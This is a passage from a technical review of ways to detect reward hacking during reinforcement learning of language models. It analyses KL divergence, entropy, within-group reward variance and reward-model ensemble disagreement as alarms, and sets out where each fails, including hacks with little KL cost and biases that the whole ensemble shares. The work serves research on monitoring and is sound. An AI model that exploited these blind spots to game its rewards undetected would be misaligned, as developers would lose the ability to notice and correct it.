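KL is even less sensitive to a rare exploit. For a 500-token response, the 0.15 nats at step 46 is 0.0003 nats per token. If KL is logged per response, the exploit would push it past Verma's suggested ceiling of 0.5 near step 58, at h ≈ 12.5%. If KL is logged per token, the exploit alone would never reach the ceiling, because even when every response uses it, KL is only −log h₀, or about 7 nats per response, which is 0.014 per token.

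Behavioural entropy isn't on a normal dashboard, since someone would have to label the responses to compute it. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, use the chain rule to split entropy into a two-way part and a remainder, and the same split works here:

total entropy = behavioural entropy + h · (entropy among exploits) + (1 − h) · (entropy among other responses).

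A 500-token response at 0.4 nats per token has about 200 nats of entropy, and the behavioural part is at most 0.69 nats. The logged per-token entropy therefore won't visibly rise and fall with the behavioural part. It will mostly reflect whether exploits are more predictable as text than honest answers, along with the usual changes in token entropy, which depend on how token probabilities covary with advantages. If exploits had 0.2 nats per token and were as long as honest answers, the logged entropy would fall from 0.40 to 0.39 at step 46 and to 0.30 at step 80, without rising first.

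### Within-group variance with binary rewards

The variance that GRPO software logs comes from small groups, so it differs slightly from h(1 − h). Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 on a prompt with probability p, and let r be the rewarded share of a group of g independent responses. The variance within the group is r(1 − r). The mean of r is p, and the mean of r² is p² + p(1 − p)/g. Subtracting one from the other gives the exact result that Aphale and Liu prove:

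expected within-group variance = p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g.

At the same p, the logged variance is therefore 25% higher with groups of 16 than with groups of 4, so an alarm threshold set for one group size doesn't apply to the other. Dividing by g − 1 when computing the variance removes this difference.

Aphale and Liu also give the probability that all rewards in a group are identical as (1 − p)^g + p^g. With groups of 16 and no honest successes, this probability is 99% at the start, 85% at step 28 and 44% at step 46. It is close to zero at step 80 and returns to 44% by step 114. Of all the quantities here, it changes most before the exploit becomes common. But p counts every rewarded response, so the probability falls in the same way when the policy starts solving hard problems honestly.

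Honest successes also make the variance peak earlier. If the other responses succeed 30% of the time, p reaches one half when h is only 29%, near step 70, and the variance then starts to fall. If they succeed more than half of the time, the variance falls from the first step, as it would in ordinary learning. The model therefore predicts a late collapse in variance only for hard prompts.

Aphale and Liu trained a coding model whose success rate fell to 2% by step 200. With groups of eight, the formula gives a variance of 0.017 and identical rewards in 85% of groups. It gives the same values for a policy that exploited a loophole in 98% of its responses.

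### Gradual padding

The forum post *Does reward hacking work via large rare behavior changes* asks whether hacking comes from a few large changes in what a model does or from many small ones. KL behaves very differently in the two cases. A single early choice may decide whether a response uses a discrete exploit, such as overwriting a test. Padding develops as the policy becomes slightly wordier at many points in every response.

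Suppose the policy chooses a wordier phrasing 10% of the time at each of 500 positions, and training raises this to 12%. The KL is 0.002 nats at each position, but it adds up to about 1.05 nats per response. That is seven times the minimum KL of an exploit at 5%, even though no single response looks unusual.

This change can also happen early, because the policy samples wordy phrasing from the start. Even if the log-odds of wordy phrasing rise at a tenth of the exploit's rate, its frequency goes from 10% to 12% in about 23 steps. By then the exploit is at 0.7% and requires less than 0.01 nats.

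Length can increase noticeably before KL does. Suppose a policy has a 10% chance of stopping after each sentence, so its answers average ten sentences. Lowering that chance to 9% makes answers 11% longer and adds only 0.006 nats of KL. Lowering it from 10% to 5% doubles the length and adds 0.33 nats. If padding consists mainly of continuing for more sentences, it should be visible in the length curve well before it is visible in KL.

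Neither movement is specific to hacking. In the reasoning runs of *Linear Dynamics*, the log-probabilities of "wait" and "but" rose steadily while those of "earlier" and "alternatively" fell. The paper suggests that this may reflect changes in how the model organises its reasoning. Many small shifts like these would raise KL early in a healthy run too.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats all prompts alike. Suppose instead that half of the prompts reach 50% hacking at step 40 and the other half at step 120. At step 80 the average h is 54%, so the two-behaviour model predicts a variance of 0.25. The actual average variance within prompts is only 0.04, because the policy nearly always hacks on the first half and rarely on the second. Within-group variance can therefore fall sharply while the overall hack rate is still near one half.

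Learning an exploit on one prompt can also make it more likely on others, an effect that Deng and colleagues include in their fitted simulator. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more diverse training lets a general strategy win even if it starts out rarer than the alternatives. An exploit that works on every prompt could therefore spread faster than the single-prompt curve suggests if training reinforces it on all of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common.

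Graded rewards, such as the scores of a reward model, make the variance signal much weaker. If scores have the same variance within each behaviour, the total variance is that variance plus h(1 − h)d², where h is the share of responses that use the exploit and d is the gap between their average score and that of other responses. With a standard deviation of 1 within each behaviour and a gap of 0.5, the exploit adds at most about 6% to the variance.

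The model also has no penalty for moving away from the reference policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that if GRPO's success probability converges, it settles at a fixed point that depends on the reference policy's success rate. In the two-behaviour model without GRPO's normalisation, a penalty of λ times KL stops the exploit's growth once its odds have risen by a factor of e^(1/λ). With λ = 0.2, the exploit levels off at about 12%. Variance and behavioural entropy then rise and stay high, so an alarm set to trigger when they collapse would never go off.

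Whether and when a real run learns to hack also depends on chance. At h = 0.09%, a batch of 256 responses contains 0.23 exploits on average, and 79% of such batches contain none. If h stays at that level until the policy first samples an exploit, about one run in ten has none in its first ten steps. In Geodesic's simulations, sampling noise could lead to hacking from some starting points that otherwise led to the honest solution, because the policy happened to sample the exploit early and training then reinforced it.

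## Experiments with a stronger reference reward: KL divergence as an alarm

KL divergence barely rises with a rare exploit, but it adds up quickly when a policy changes a little at every token, as can happen when the policy learns to score higher on a reward model. KL should therefore be a suitable warning signal in experiments with learned reward models. Testing this with human ratings at every checkpoint would be expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model instead.

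### The gold-reward design

This "gold" reward model had six billion parameters, and its scores defined the true reward. Gao and colleagues used them to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels, then used PPO to train policies against the proxies. The policies never trained on the gold scores, so those scores could serve as an independent check. Most runs had no KL penalty. The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell.

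They also tried best-of-n sampling, which changes no weights: the policy generates n answers, and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. One prompt was the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 answers, the top one was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it was an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55. A sponge is the correct answer, so the gold model was wrong to score potholes higher. The experiment can therefore measure how far a policy exploits differences between the proxy and the gold model, but it can't detect flaws that they share.

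### Where the true reward peaks

With d as the square root of the KL from the starting policy, the gold score in the reinforcement learning runs followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are fitted constants. The slope is α − β − β log d. Setting it to zero gives the peak:

log d* = α/β − 1, so KL* = exp( 2(α/β − 1) ).

The gold score peaks at βd* and falls back to its starting value of 0 at d = e · d*, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

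Gao and colleagues plot their coefficients instead of listing them, so take α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 as an illustration. The peak is then at a KL of e⁴, or about 55 nats. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the training step, which means that d grew roughly in a straight line. If d grows by 0.1 per step, the run looks like this:

| Step | KL (nats) | KL growth per step | True reward |
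|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.6 | 1.14 |
| 50 | 25 | 1.0 | 1.39 |
| 74 | 55 | 1.5 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.0 | 1.39 |
| 150 | 225 | 3.0 | 0.88 |
| 200 | 400 | 4.0 | 0.02 |

The KL curve shows nothing unusual at the peak at step 74. The proxy score doesn't reveal the peak either, since it eventually grew roughly in proportion to d. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) argues that the two curves together give no signal that quality is falling. That is true of their shapes, but an engineer who had already measured the peak for a given reward model could use the KL level to estimate how close a new run was to it.

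The estimate wouldn't need to be very precise. In the example, the true reward is within 5% of its peak from about step 52 to step 98, so an alarm 20 steps late would lose little of the true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also gives some reason to expect only one peak. It proves that when a single setting controls how strongly a method optimises the proxy, the true reward can change direction at most once as the setting increases, under fairly general conditions. A training run may not meet those conditions, because its path also depends on chance and on the optimiser.

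### How far a KL threshold carries over

The KL at which the gold score peaks in one run also applies to some new runs but not others. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, so a threshold measured on the small policy would have worked for the large one.

Changing the reward model is a bigger problem. In the reinforcement learning fits, α could be held constant while β fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew. The peak depends exponentially on α/β, so small changes in β move it a long way. In the example, lowering β from 0.20 to 0.18 moves the peak from 55 nats to 106. Anyone who retrains the reward model would have to measure the peak again.

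Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach the peak in reference reward and to fall from it. Best-of-n has a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n, so even picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of only about 6 nats. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods.

A later experiment shows that a fixed KL threshold can fail. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) repeated the whole process four times, each time labelling responses from the latest policy and training a new proxy. The policy had 410 million parameters and the gold model 7 billion, and most settings had eight random seeds. In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores even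 at high KL. A policy at 200 nats could therefore be about to collapse or doing fine, depending on how the proxy had been trained.

Gao and colleagues had predicted something similar. If k fresh reward models each cover an equal part of the distance, and α and β stay the same, their formula becomes d(α − β log d + β log k). The peak moves to k times the distance, or k² times the KL. With four rounds, a peak at 55 nats would move to about 870. Wolf and colleagues' most robust runs restarted the policy in every round, so they don't test this formula directly, but the change is in the predicted direction.

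Some of their other runs continued from the previous round's policy, so they began the new round with a high KL already built up from the original model. An alarm on the KL level would go off at the first step. Resetting the reference to the latest policy would silence the alarm without undoing any hack already learned. The runs that continued from an over-optimised policy often failed to recover.

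### What a KL penalty changes

Gao and colleagues found that subtracting λ times KL from the reward did not lead to a better policy at the same KL. Across penalty strengths, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run earlier would have done. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend heavily on their training settings.

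Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues' measurements contradict this, at least in their setting.

A later result also seems to favour the penalty, though it doesn't compare runs at equal KL. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a two-billion-parameter model with PPO and had a separate language model compare its answers with those of the starting policy. Raising the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and raised the win rate. They compared the runs after equal amounts of training data, so a penalty that only slows the policy down would look better if the weaker penalty had let the policy go past its peak. Capping the reward had a similar effect to raising the coefficient.

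A KL penalty might also fail to separate exploits from correct solutions if a test gives both the same reward. The ideal policy under the penalty multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(reward/λ), where λ is the penalty strength, and rescales the total to 1. Exploits and correct solutions get the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. If the reference policy solves a problem correctly 9% of the time and exploits the test 1% of the time, one in ten rewarded responses is an exploit at every penalty strength. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves this for individual prompts. Real policies share weights across prompts, and the paper finds that this sharing can either suppress or amplify hacking.

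In this example, KL can rise from 0 to 2.3 nats as the penalty weakens, while the hack rate rises from 1% to 10% and the rate of honest solutions from 9% to 90%. The increase in KL mostly reflects better performance.

### The growth rate as an alarm

Because the KL level depends so much on the reward model, an engineer might instead watch how fast KL grows. This would formalise Verma's reading of sudden spikes.

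In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, however, KL grew quadratically, so each step added more KL than the last from the beginning, both while the true reward was rising and while it was falling. An alarm triggered by acceleration would go off almost immediately.

A different problem with a threshold on the growth rate is that the timing of its alarm depends on the learning rate. In the table above, growth reaches 1 nat per step at step 50, which is 24 steps before the peak. If a lower learning rate halves the speed at which d grows, the peak moves to step 148, but growth doesn't reach 1 nat per step until step 200. The alarm then comes 52 steps after the peak, even though the policy passes through the same KL values and has the same true reward at each of them.

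Policy size also affects how fast KL grows. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, the larger policy's KL grew less over the same number of steps, even though the peak was at almost the same KL. So a threshold on the KL level would have carried over between the two policies, but a threshold on its growth rate would not.

A penalty can hide the problem altogether. With stronger penalties, KL settled at a constant value. In the illustrative run, a penalty that holds KL at 100 nats would leave the policy past its peak even though KL was no longer growing. Some runs reset the reference policy at intervals, which *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) associates with more accurate rewards. KL drops to zero at each reset and then grows again, so its slopes before and after can't be compared without adjusting for the reset.

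A sudden jump in KL (as opposed to steady acceleration) is limited as a sign of hacking because it can have other causes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, lists four causes: too high a learning rate, reward hacking, collapse onto a single response template, and one batch with extreme advantages. An engineer can rule some of these out by checking the learning-rate schedule and reading the responses, but most of the evidence then comes from the responses rather than from KL.

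### Noise, spikes and the choice of estimator

The logged KL is an estimate, and its growth rate is noisier because it is the difference between two estimates. KL is the mean of the log-ratio log p(y) − log q(y) over the policy's responses. If the log-ratio is normally distributed, its variance must be twice its mean, because q(y)/p(y) averages 1 over those responses. At a KL of 50 nats, the log-ratio therefore has a standard deviation of 10. Its average over 256 responses has a standard error of about 0.6, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.9. For comparison, KL grows by about 1.4 nats per step at that point in the illustrative run.

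Averaging solves most of this problem. Comparing consecutive ten-step averages reduces the error in the growth rate to about 0.03 nats per step, but the estimate then lags by about ten steps.

Occasional extreme values are harder to deal with. Software commonly uses one of two formulas. If r is a token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy, they are

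K1 = −log r,

K3 = r − 1 − log r.

K1 and K3 both have the right average. K3 adds r − 1 to K1, and this term averages to zero over the current policy's tokens. K3 is never negative and usually varies less than K1. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes K3 as the version used in common implementations of GRPO.

But K3 contains r itself, which can be enormous. If the policy samples a token to which it gives a probability of 0.1% while the reference policy gives it 50%, r is 500, K1 is −6.2 and K3 is about 493. In a batch of 256 responses, that one token raises the average KL by 1.9 nats per response. If the probabilities are swapped, K1 is 6.2 and K3 is 5.2, so neither spikes.

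So the largest K3 spikes come from tokens that are now very unlikely under the policy but still likely under the reference policy. A new exploit shows the opposite pattern, because it uses text that is unlikely under the reference policy. A K3 spike is therefore poor evidence of a new exploit.

In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), the K3 estimator produced rare, extreme spikes that derailed training, while an estimator based on the squared log-ratio stayed smooth. The paper used diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right, and applied K3 to whole sequences. Exponentiating an error over a whole sequence probably makes the spikes larger than they would be with single tokens.

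The estimator can also disrupt training when it is part of the penalty. Shah and colleagues trained models of seven and eight billion parameters on mathematics, with a reward that compared the final answer with the correct one. They tried each formula both as a deduction from the reward and as a term in the loss, the quantity that the optimiser minimises directly:

| Estimator | Deducted from the reward | Added to the loss |
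|---|---|---|
| K1 | Stable | Unstable |
| K3 | Collapsed | Stable |

Adding K1 to the loss contributes only noise to the updates, because its expected gradient is zero. In the seven-billion-parameter model, this caused instability at two of the four penalty strengths. The reward left little room for hacking, so it would have been wrong to attribute the instability to a hack. The estimator and its placement are worth checking before investigating the reward.

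The direction of KL also determines what it can detect. The usual version averages over the current policy's responses, while the other averages over the starting policy's. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) compares the two in a simple model where the starting policy's outputs follow a bell curve. If the trained policy moves 5% of its outputs to a region six standard deviations away, the usual KL is about 0.70 nats and the other is about 0.05. The usual KL also grows as the new behaviour becomes more extreme, while the other hardly changes.

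When a policy drops one of two common behaviours and adds no new one, the usual KL is instead smaller than KL in the other direction, at 0.69 nats compared with 8.31. Logging both could help an engineer distinguish a new behaviour from a loss of variety, although neither shows whether a new behaviour is a hack.

### Large reward gains at almost no KL

Some hacks might raise the reward enormously while barely increasing KL. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this is possible when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential.

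The proof works by making a few huge rewards slightly more common. Choose a high reward t and raise the chance of exceeding it to c/t. The mean reward goes up by roughly c or more, however large t is. For a rare event, the cost is approximately

KL ≈ (c/t) · log( (c/t) / q ),

where q is the event's original probability.

Suppose rewards under the reference policy have a heavy tail, with a 1/t² chance of exceeding t. A policy that exceeds t = 1,000 once in a hundred responses has a KL divergence of about 0.09 nats from the reference policy. A policy that exceeds t = 100,000 once in ten thousand responses has a KL divergence of about 0.001 nats. Both policies gain at least 10 in mean reward. If the tail is light, with an e^(−t) chance of exceeding t, the same gain takes about 10 nats at either threshold.

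Kwa and colleagues show that the true reward of such a policy can stay close to that of the starting model. An alarm on either the level or the growth rate of KL would miss the hack. The reward log would be a better place to look, since one response with a reward of 100,000 raises the mean of a batch of 256 by about 390.

It is less clear whether this happens in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The scores looked approximately normal in most of their samples, which suggests light-tailed errors, but one set, in which a reward model scored random tokens, was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1% of responses would raise a policy's mean reward by less than 0.03 and its KL divergence by 13.35 nats, a very small gain for that much divergence. Even with heavy tails, the theorem only proves that policies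 with high reward and low KL exist. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training would more likely drive both reward and KL up.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a test that gives 0 or 1, because bounded rewards can't have heavy tails. A policy can still hack such a test with only a small increase in KL. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* gives the example of a flattering tone, which may add little to the overall KL.

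### Healthy runs and false alarms

A useful new skill can raise KL just as much as an exploit. The minimum KL in the two-behaviour model is the same whether the behaviour that spreads is a trick for passing tests or a better way to solve the problems. Gao and colleagues add that a policy can raise KL by drifting in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold score.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* turns this into a general limit. A policy can write the same responses and receive the same rewards on two tasks, even if every rewarded response is correct in one task and some are wrong in the other. The training records are then identical, so any alarm that uses only those records must go off equally often in both tasks, and its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. This includes alarms based on KL, entropy or reward variance.

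Real alarms can do better than this if hacks usually differ from honest work in ways the record captures, for instance by being further from the reference policy. That has to be measured, and none of these experiments reports how often an alarm on KL growth would go off in a healthy run. Most weren't designed to, since they train long enough for the true reward to fall and have few healthy runs to count.

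Training some policies directly on the gold model would provide a control for the gold-reward design. These policies can't hack the reward as the experiment defines hacking, because their proxy and true reward are the same, so any alarm they trigger would be false. Matching their learning rate, penalty and estimator to the other runs would rule out most other explanations for a rise in KL.

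## Experiments with several reward models: disagreement as an alarm

KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, but not whether the reward model is still reliable for the responses the policy now produces. Disagreement among several reward models is meant to measure that reliability more directly.

If a reward model gives two answers to the same prompt the scores r(a) and r(b), it predicts that people prefer a with probability

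1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))),

and training adjusts the scores to fit people's choices. Suppose that no answer in the training data contains a numbered list. The data then give the model no direct reason to like or dislike lists, so its reaction to one depends on its random starting weights and on side effects of learning other things. This is why two models with different random seeds can agree on familiar answers and still treat lists quite differently.

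If k models give a response the scores r₁ to r_k, with mean r̄, the ensemble standard deviation is

s = √( Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² / (k − 1) ).

Suppose five reward models score two responses. The first response gets 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.16. The second gets 0.3, 0.4, 1.1, 2.2 and 3.0, with a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 1.17. Training a policy to maximise the mean will favour the second response, although its score is less reliable.

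Raw scores can also disagree because each model's zero point is arbitrary. Only the difference between two answers' scores affects the predicted preference, so a model could add 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt and fit the data equally well. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this with a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

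### Disagreement grows during training

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles using the gold-reward design. They trained five small reward models on the same data with different seeds, then trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with PPO to maximise the mean of the five scores. The variance among the scores almost tripled during training. In another experiment, they mislabelled 25% of the preference pairs to imitate disagreement among human raters. The variance then started much higher and grew about 2.5-fold. A threshold chosen with clean labels might therefore trigger the alarm at the first step with noisy ones, so it makes more sense to measure disagreement relative to its value at the start of the run.

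Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and varied the reward models more. For each task and model size, they pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models. On familiar pairs of Reddit summaries, the largest models picked the preferred summary about 71% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. During reinforcement learning, their rankings of the policy's summaries diverged, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

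Reward models disagreed more when they differed in pretraining seed than when they differed only in fine-tuning seed. When two of the largest models each picked the best of 64 summaries, they made the same choice 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 26% of the time if they didn't. Ensembles whose members share a pretrained model, like those of Coste and colleagues, therefore probably understate how uncertain the scores are.

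The same comparison shows that disagreement can grow, and could set off an alarm, while optimisation is still improving quality. When a reward model picked the better of two candidate summaries, it rated its pick 0.15 points higher than models with different pretraining did. With 64 candidates, the gap was 0.53. But the other models also rated the picks higher as the number of candidates grew. According to a larger reward model, the summaries picked from 64 beat those of the starting policy 85% of the time.

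### Hacks that every model rewards

Disagreement can also stay low during a hack. Eisenstein and colleagues found several habits that policies learned from the ensemble as well as from its individual members:

| Task | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | Share of answers containing lists rose to roughly 50%, from about 8% in the preference data |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Length doubled, as did the longest passage copied from the post |
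| Factual news summaries | Summaries became shorter and left out numbers |

Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so there was no obvious reason in the preference data to favour them. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. There, all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

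An invented example shows how little disagreement a shared bias toward length may cause. Suppose five reward models add 0.46, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54 points for every extra 100 tokens, and their scores otherwise differ with a standard deviation of 0.30. If the policy pads its answers with 200 useless tokens, the mean score rises by 1 point, but the standard deviation rises only to about 0.31 because all five models reward length almost equally.

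Coste and colleagues were more optimistic about ensembles, possibly because the gold model that defined their true reward also labelled their data. Apart from the random errors they added, the labels were correct by definition. Human labels can contain consistent biases, which every member of the ensemble can learn.

### Shared error and individual error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show mathematically which errors disagreement misses. In a simple version of their model,

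score from model i = true quality + c + uᵢ,

where c is an error that all J models make on the response and uᵢ is an error specific to model i. If these errors are independent and average to zero, then

error variance of the mean score = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J,

with disagreement measured as a variance. The shared error c makes the mean score less accurate but has no effect on disagreement.

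If five reward models have a shared error with Var(c) = 0.04 and individual errors with Var(u) = 1, their expected disagreement is 0.80 and the error variance of their mean is 0.24. With Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.1, disagreement falls tenfold to 0.08, but the error variance rises about fourfold to 1.02.

Detecting the error c requires evidence about quality beyond the scores, because the scores would be the same if the response really were better by c.

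A larger ensemble also doesn't help much when its members make similar mistakes. If ρ is the average correlation between their errors, J models are equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. Afrin and Shihab found that panels of four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine language-model judges was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

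Even individual errors don't always make disagreement rise under optimisation. If the errors uᵢ are normally distributed with the same variance for every response, their mean is independent of their spread, so choosing responses with a high mean score doesn't change the expected disagreement. The alarm works only if the policy moves to responses with a larger Var(u), as it would if the models' errors varied more on unfamiliar text.

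It is not clear how reliably this happens. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) compared an ensemble's uncertainty with its actual error on synthetic data. Larger ensembles did better, but the correlation was weak even in the best case.

### Timing

Disagreement gives advance warning only if it rises before the proxy and true rewards separate. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) come closest to testing this in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. They saved responses every 10 PPO steps and computed the gold score, the proxy score and several measures of uncertainty. On Reddit summaries, disagreement among three reward models of three billion parameters did not rise steadily as the proxy and gold scores separated, and using five models didn't help. A measure based on distance from the reward model's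 training data generally rose with the gap. But Zhang and colleagues compare uncertainty and the gap at the same step and report no lead time, so their results show only that the distance-based measure and the gap generally rise together.

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) correlate ensemble disagreement with the gap over time. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on preference data three times, varying the strength of a term meant to keep it near its reference policy. They then trained each version on school mathematics against three small reward models, using the share of correct answers as the true reward. They describe the three correlations as "moderate", "higher" and "highest" but give no numbers.

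The gap is also hard to interpret because it was mostly negative. By the paper's definition, this means that the rescaled proxy reward was below the rescaled true reward, whereas a hack should produce the opposite. In one setting the gap reached about −3 million, probably because the rescaling divides by a starting reward that can be close to zero. Between the middle and strongest settings, the paper's measure of cumulative damage rose from 43.0 to 145.8, while mean disagreement rose only from 2.03 to 2.09. With so few settings and such an unstable measure, the study is weak evidence that disagreement tracks hacking, and it doesn't show that disagreement precedes hacking.

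The earlier experiments don't settle the timing either. Eisenstein and colleagues checked agreement every 2,000 steps, so they could not have seen a lead shorter than that. Coste and colleagues report how much variance grew, but not whether it grew before the gold score peaked. The current evidence therefore supports treating disagreement as a signal that appears at the same time as some hacks. None of these studies tests whether disagreement improves predictions of the later gap over using the current gap alone, and none reports a false-alarm rate.

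### Using disagreement as a penalty

Most of this research uses disagreement to prevent hacking rather than to detect it. Coste and colleagues trained some policies on

mean score − λ · variance of the scores,

so that a response earned less when the models disagreed about it. With noisy labels, the variance then rose by only about 20% during training. The penalty improved the policy. Combined with a KL coefficient of 0.01, it prevented over-optimisation, whereas a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

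However, the penalty also removes much of the signal an alarm would use. Suppose λ = 0.5 and one exploit raises the mean score by 1 and the variance by 3. This lowers the reward by 0.5, so training discourages it. Another exploit raises all the scores by 1 and leaves the variance unchanged, so the reward rises by 1 and training reinforces it. The hacks that survive the penalty are mostly ones that disagreement can't detect, so a flat disagreement curve is weak evidence that the run is healthy. In Coste and colleagues' experiments without a KL penalty, penalising variance reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. An alarm set at a doubling of variance would probably still not have gone off.

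Other experiments show the same flattening. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024), which builds its ensemble from small add-on modules to save memory, policies trained on the mean score over-optimised it. Adding an uncertainty penalty kept disagreement within a narrow range and eliminated the over-optimisation. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that uncertainty stayed stable once they used it in training. In both cases the true reward also improved, so the flat curve was accurate, but confirming that required the gold model.

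The penalty is less useful when the models share errors. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on Reddit summaries with their smallest reward models and weakest KL penalty, then scored the results with a larger reward model. Policies trained with a single reward model scored −1.78, and those trained with the mean of five models with different pretraining scored −0.82. Subtracting the standard deviation from that mean gave a slightly worse score of −0.96. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) assumes that higher uncertainty accompanies larger possible reward errors, but a shared error can be large even when measured uncertainty is low.

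An engineer who wants both a penalty and an alarm can keep some reward models out of training and use them only for monitoring. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of the data, then used one to train the policy and the other to check it. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved further from its starting point. The two models shared pretraining data, so the gap may understate the hacking.

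### Dropout, distance and outside judges

Dropout can estimate disagreement with less compute than training several reward models. One reward model scores the same response several times, with a different random set of the network's units switched off each time, and the spread of the scores serves as the estimate. The scores all come from the same weights and training data, so they probably share most of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that dropout may fail in the same way as ensembles, because it doesn't measure distance from the training data.

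The measure that worked best for Zhang and colleagues does estimate this distance. If e is the list of numbers that represents a response in the reward model's last layer, the uncertainty is

U = b √( eᵀ M⁻¹ e ), with M = λI + Σ eₙeₙᵀ,

where the sum runs over the training responses, I is the identity matrix, and b and λ are constants. Suppose λ = 1 and the training responses contribute 10,000 to M along one direction and 1 along another. A response of length 1 in the common direction has an uncertainty of 0.01b, and one in the rare direction 0.71b. This can flag an unfamiliar response even when every reward model would overrate it. But it also flags useful novelty, and it misses exploits that resemble the training data.

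Judges from other model families provide more independent evidence. Eisenstein and colleagues detected more hacking with a separate language model not trained on the preference data than with a larger reward model trained on it. With an outside judge, the training judge's score minus the outside judge's score is better to log than the standard deviation, because the difference shows which judge scored higher. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the two judges' scores every 20 steps and checks whether the difference grows, which a constant bias in either judge can't cause.

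*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares training with a weak judge to training with a stronger one. With the weak judge on science questions, a panel of models from three families rejected 63% of the newly credited rubric items early in training and 75% later. With the stronger judge, the rejected share stayed between 19% and 28% with no upward trend, so an alarm triggered by a rising share would have gone off only with the weak judge.

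But the panel graded answers against the same rubric as the training judge, so it couldn't detect qualities that the rubric left out. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews this experiment and notes that judges without the rubric preferred the starting model on 78.4% of prompts, even when the training judge was strong. It also describes policies that were trained against reasoning judges and produced outputs that fooled the stronger gold judge as well. An evaluating judge can therefore be more or less independent of the training judge.

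| Method | Hacks it can reveal | Hacks it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Different fine-tuning seeds | Quirks of one reward model | Errors from shared pretraining or data |
| Different pretraining seeds | Quirks of one pretrained model | Lists, padding and copying that all models reward |
| Dropout | Responses with unstable scores | Errors that one model makes consistently |
| Distance from training data | Unfamiliar responses, even if all models agree | Exploits that resemble the training data |
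| Outside judges with the same rubric | Items the training judge wrongly credits | Flaws the rubric doesn't mention |
| Outside judges without the rubric | Loss of overall quality | Biases common to language-model judges |

Outside judges are also too expensive to run on every response. The rubric study used its panel only every 25 steps, on 300 prompts per domain.

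## Changes to the training algorithm: what response length growth shows

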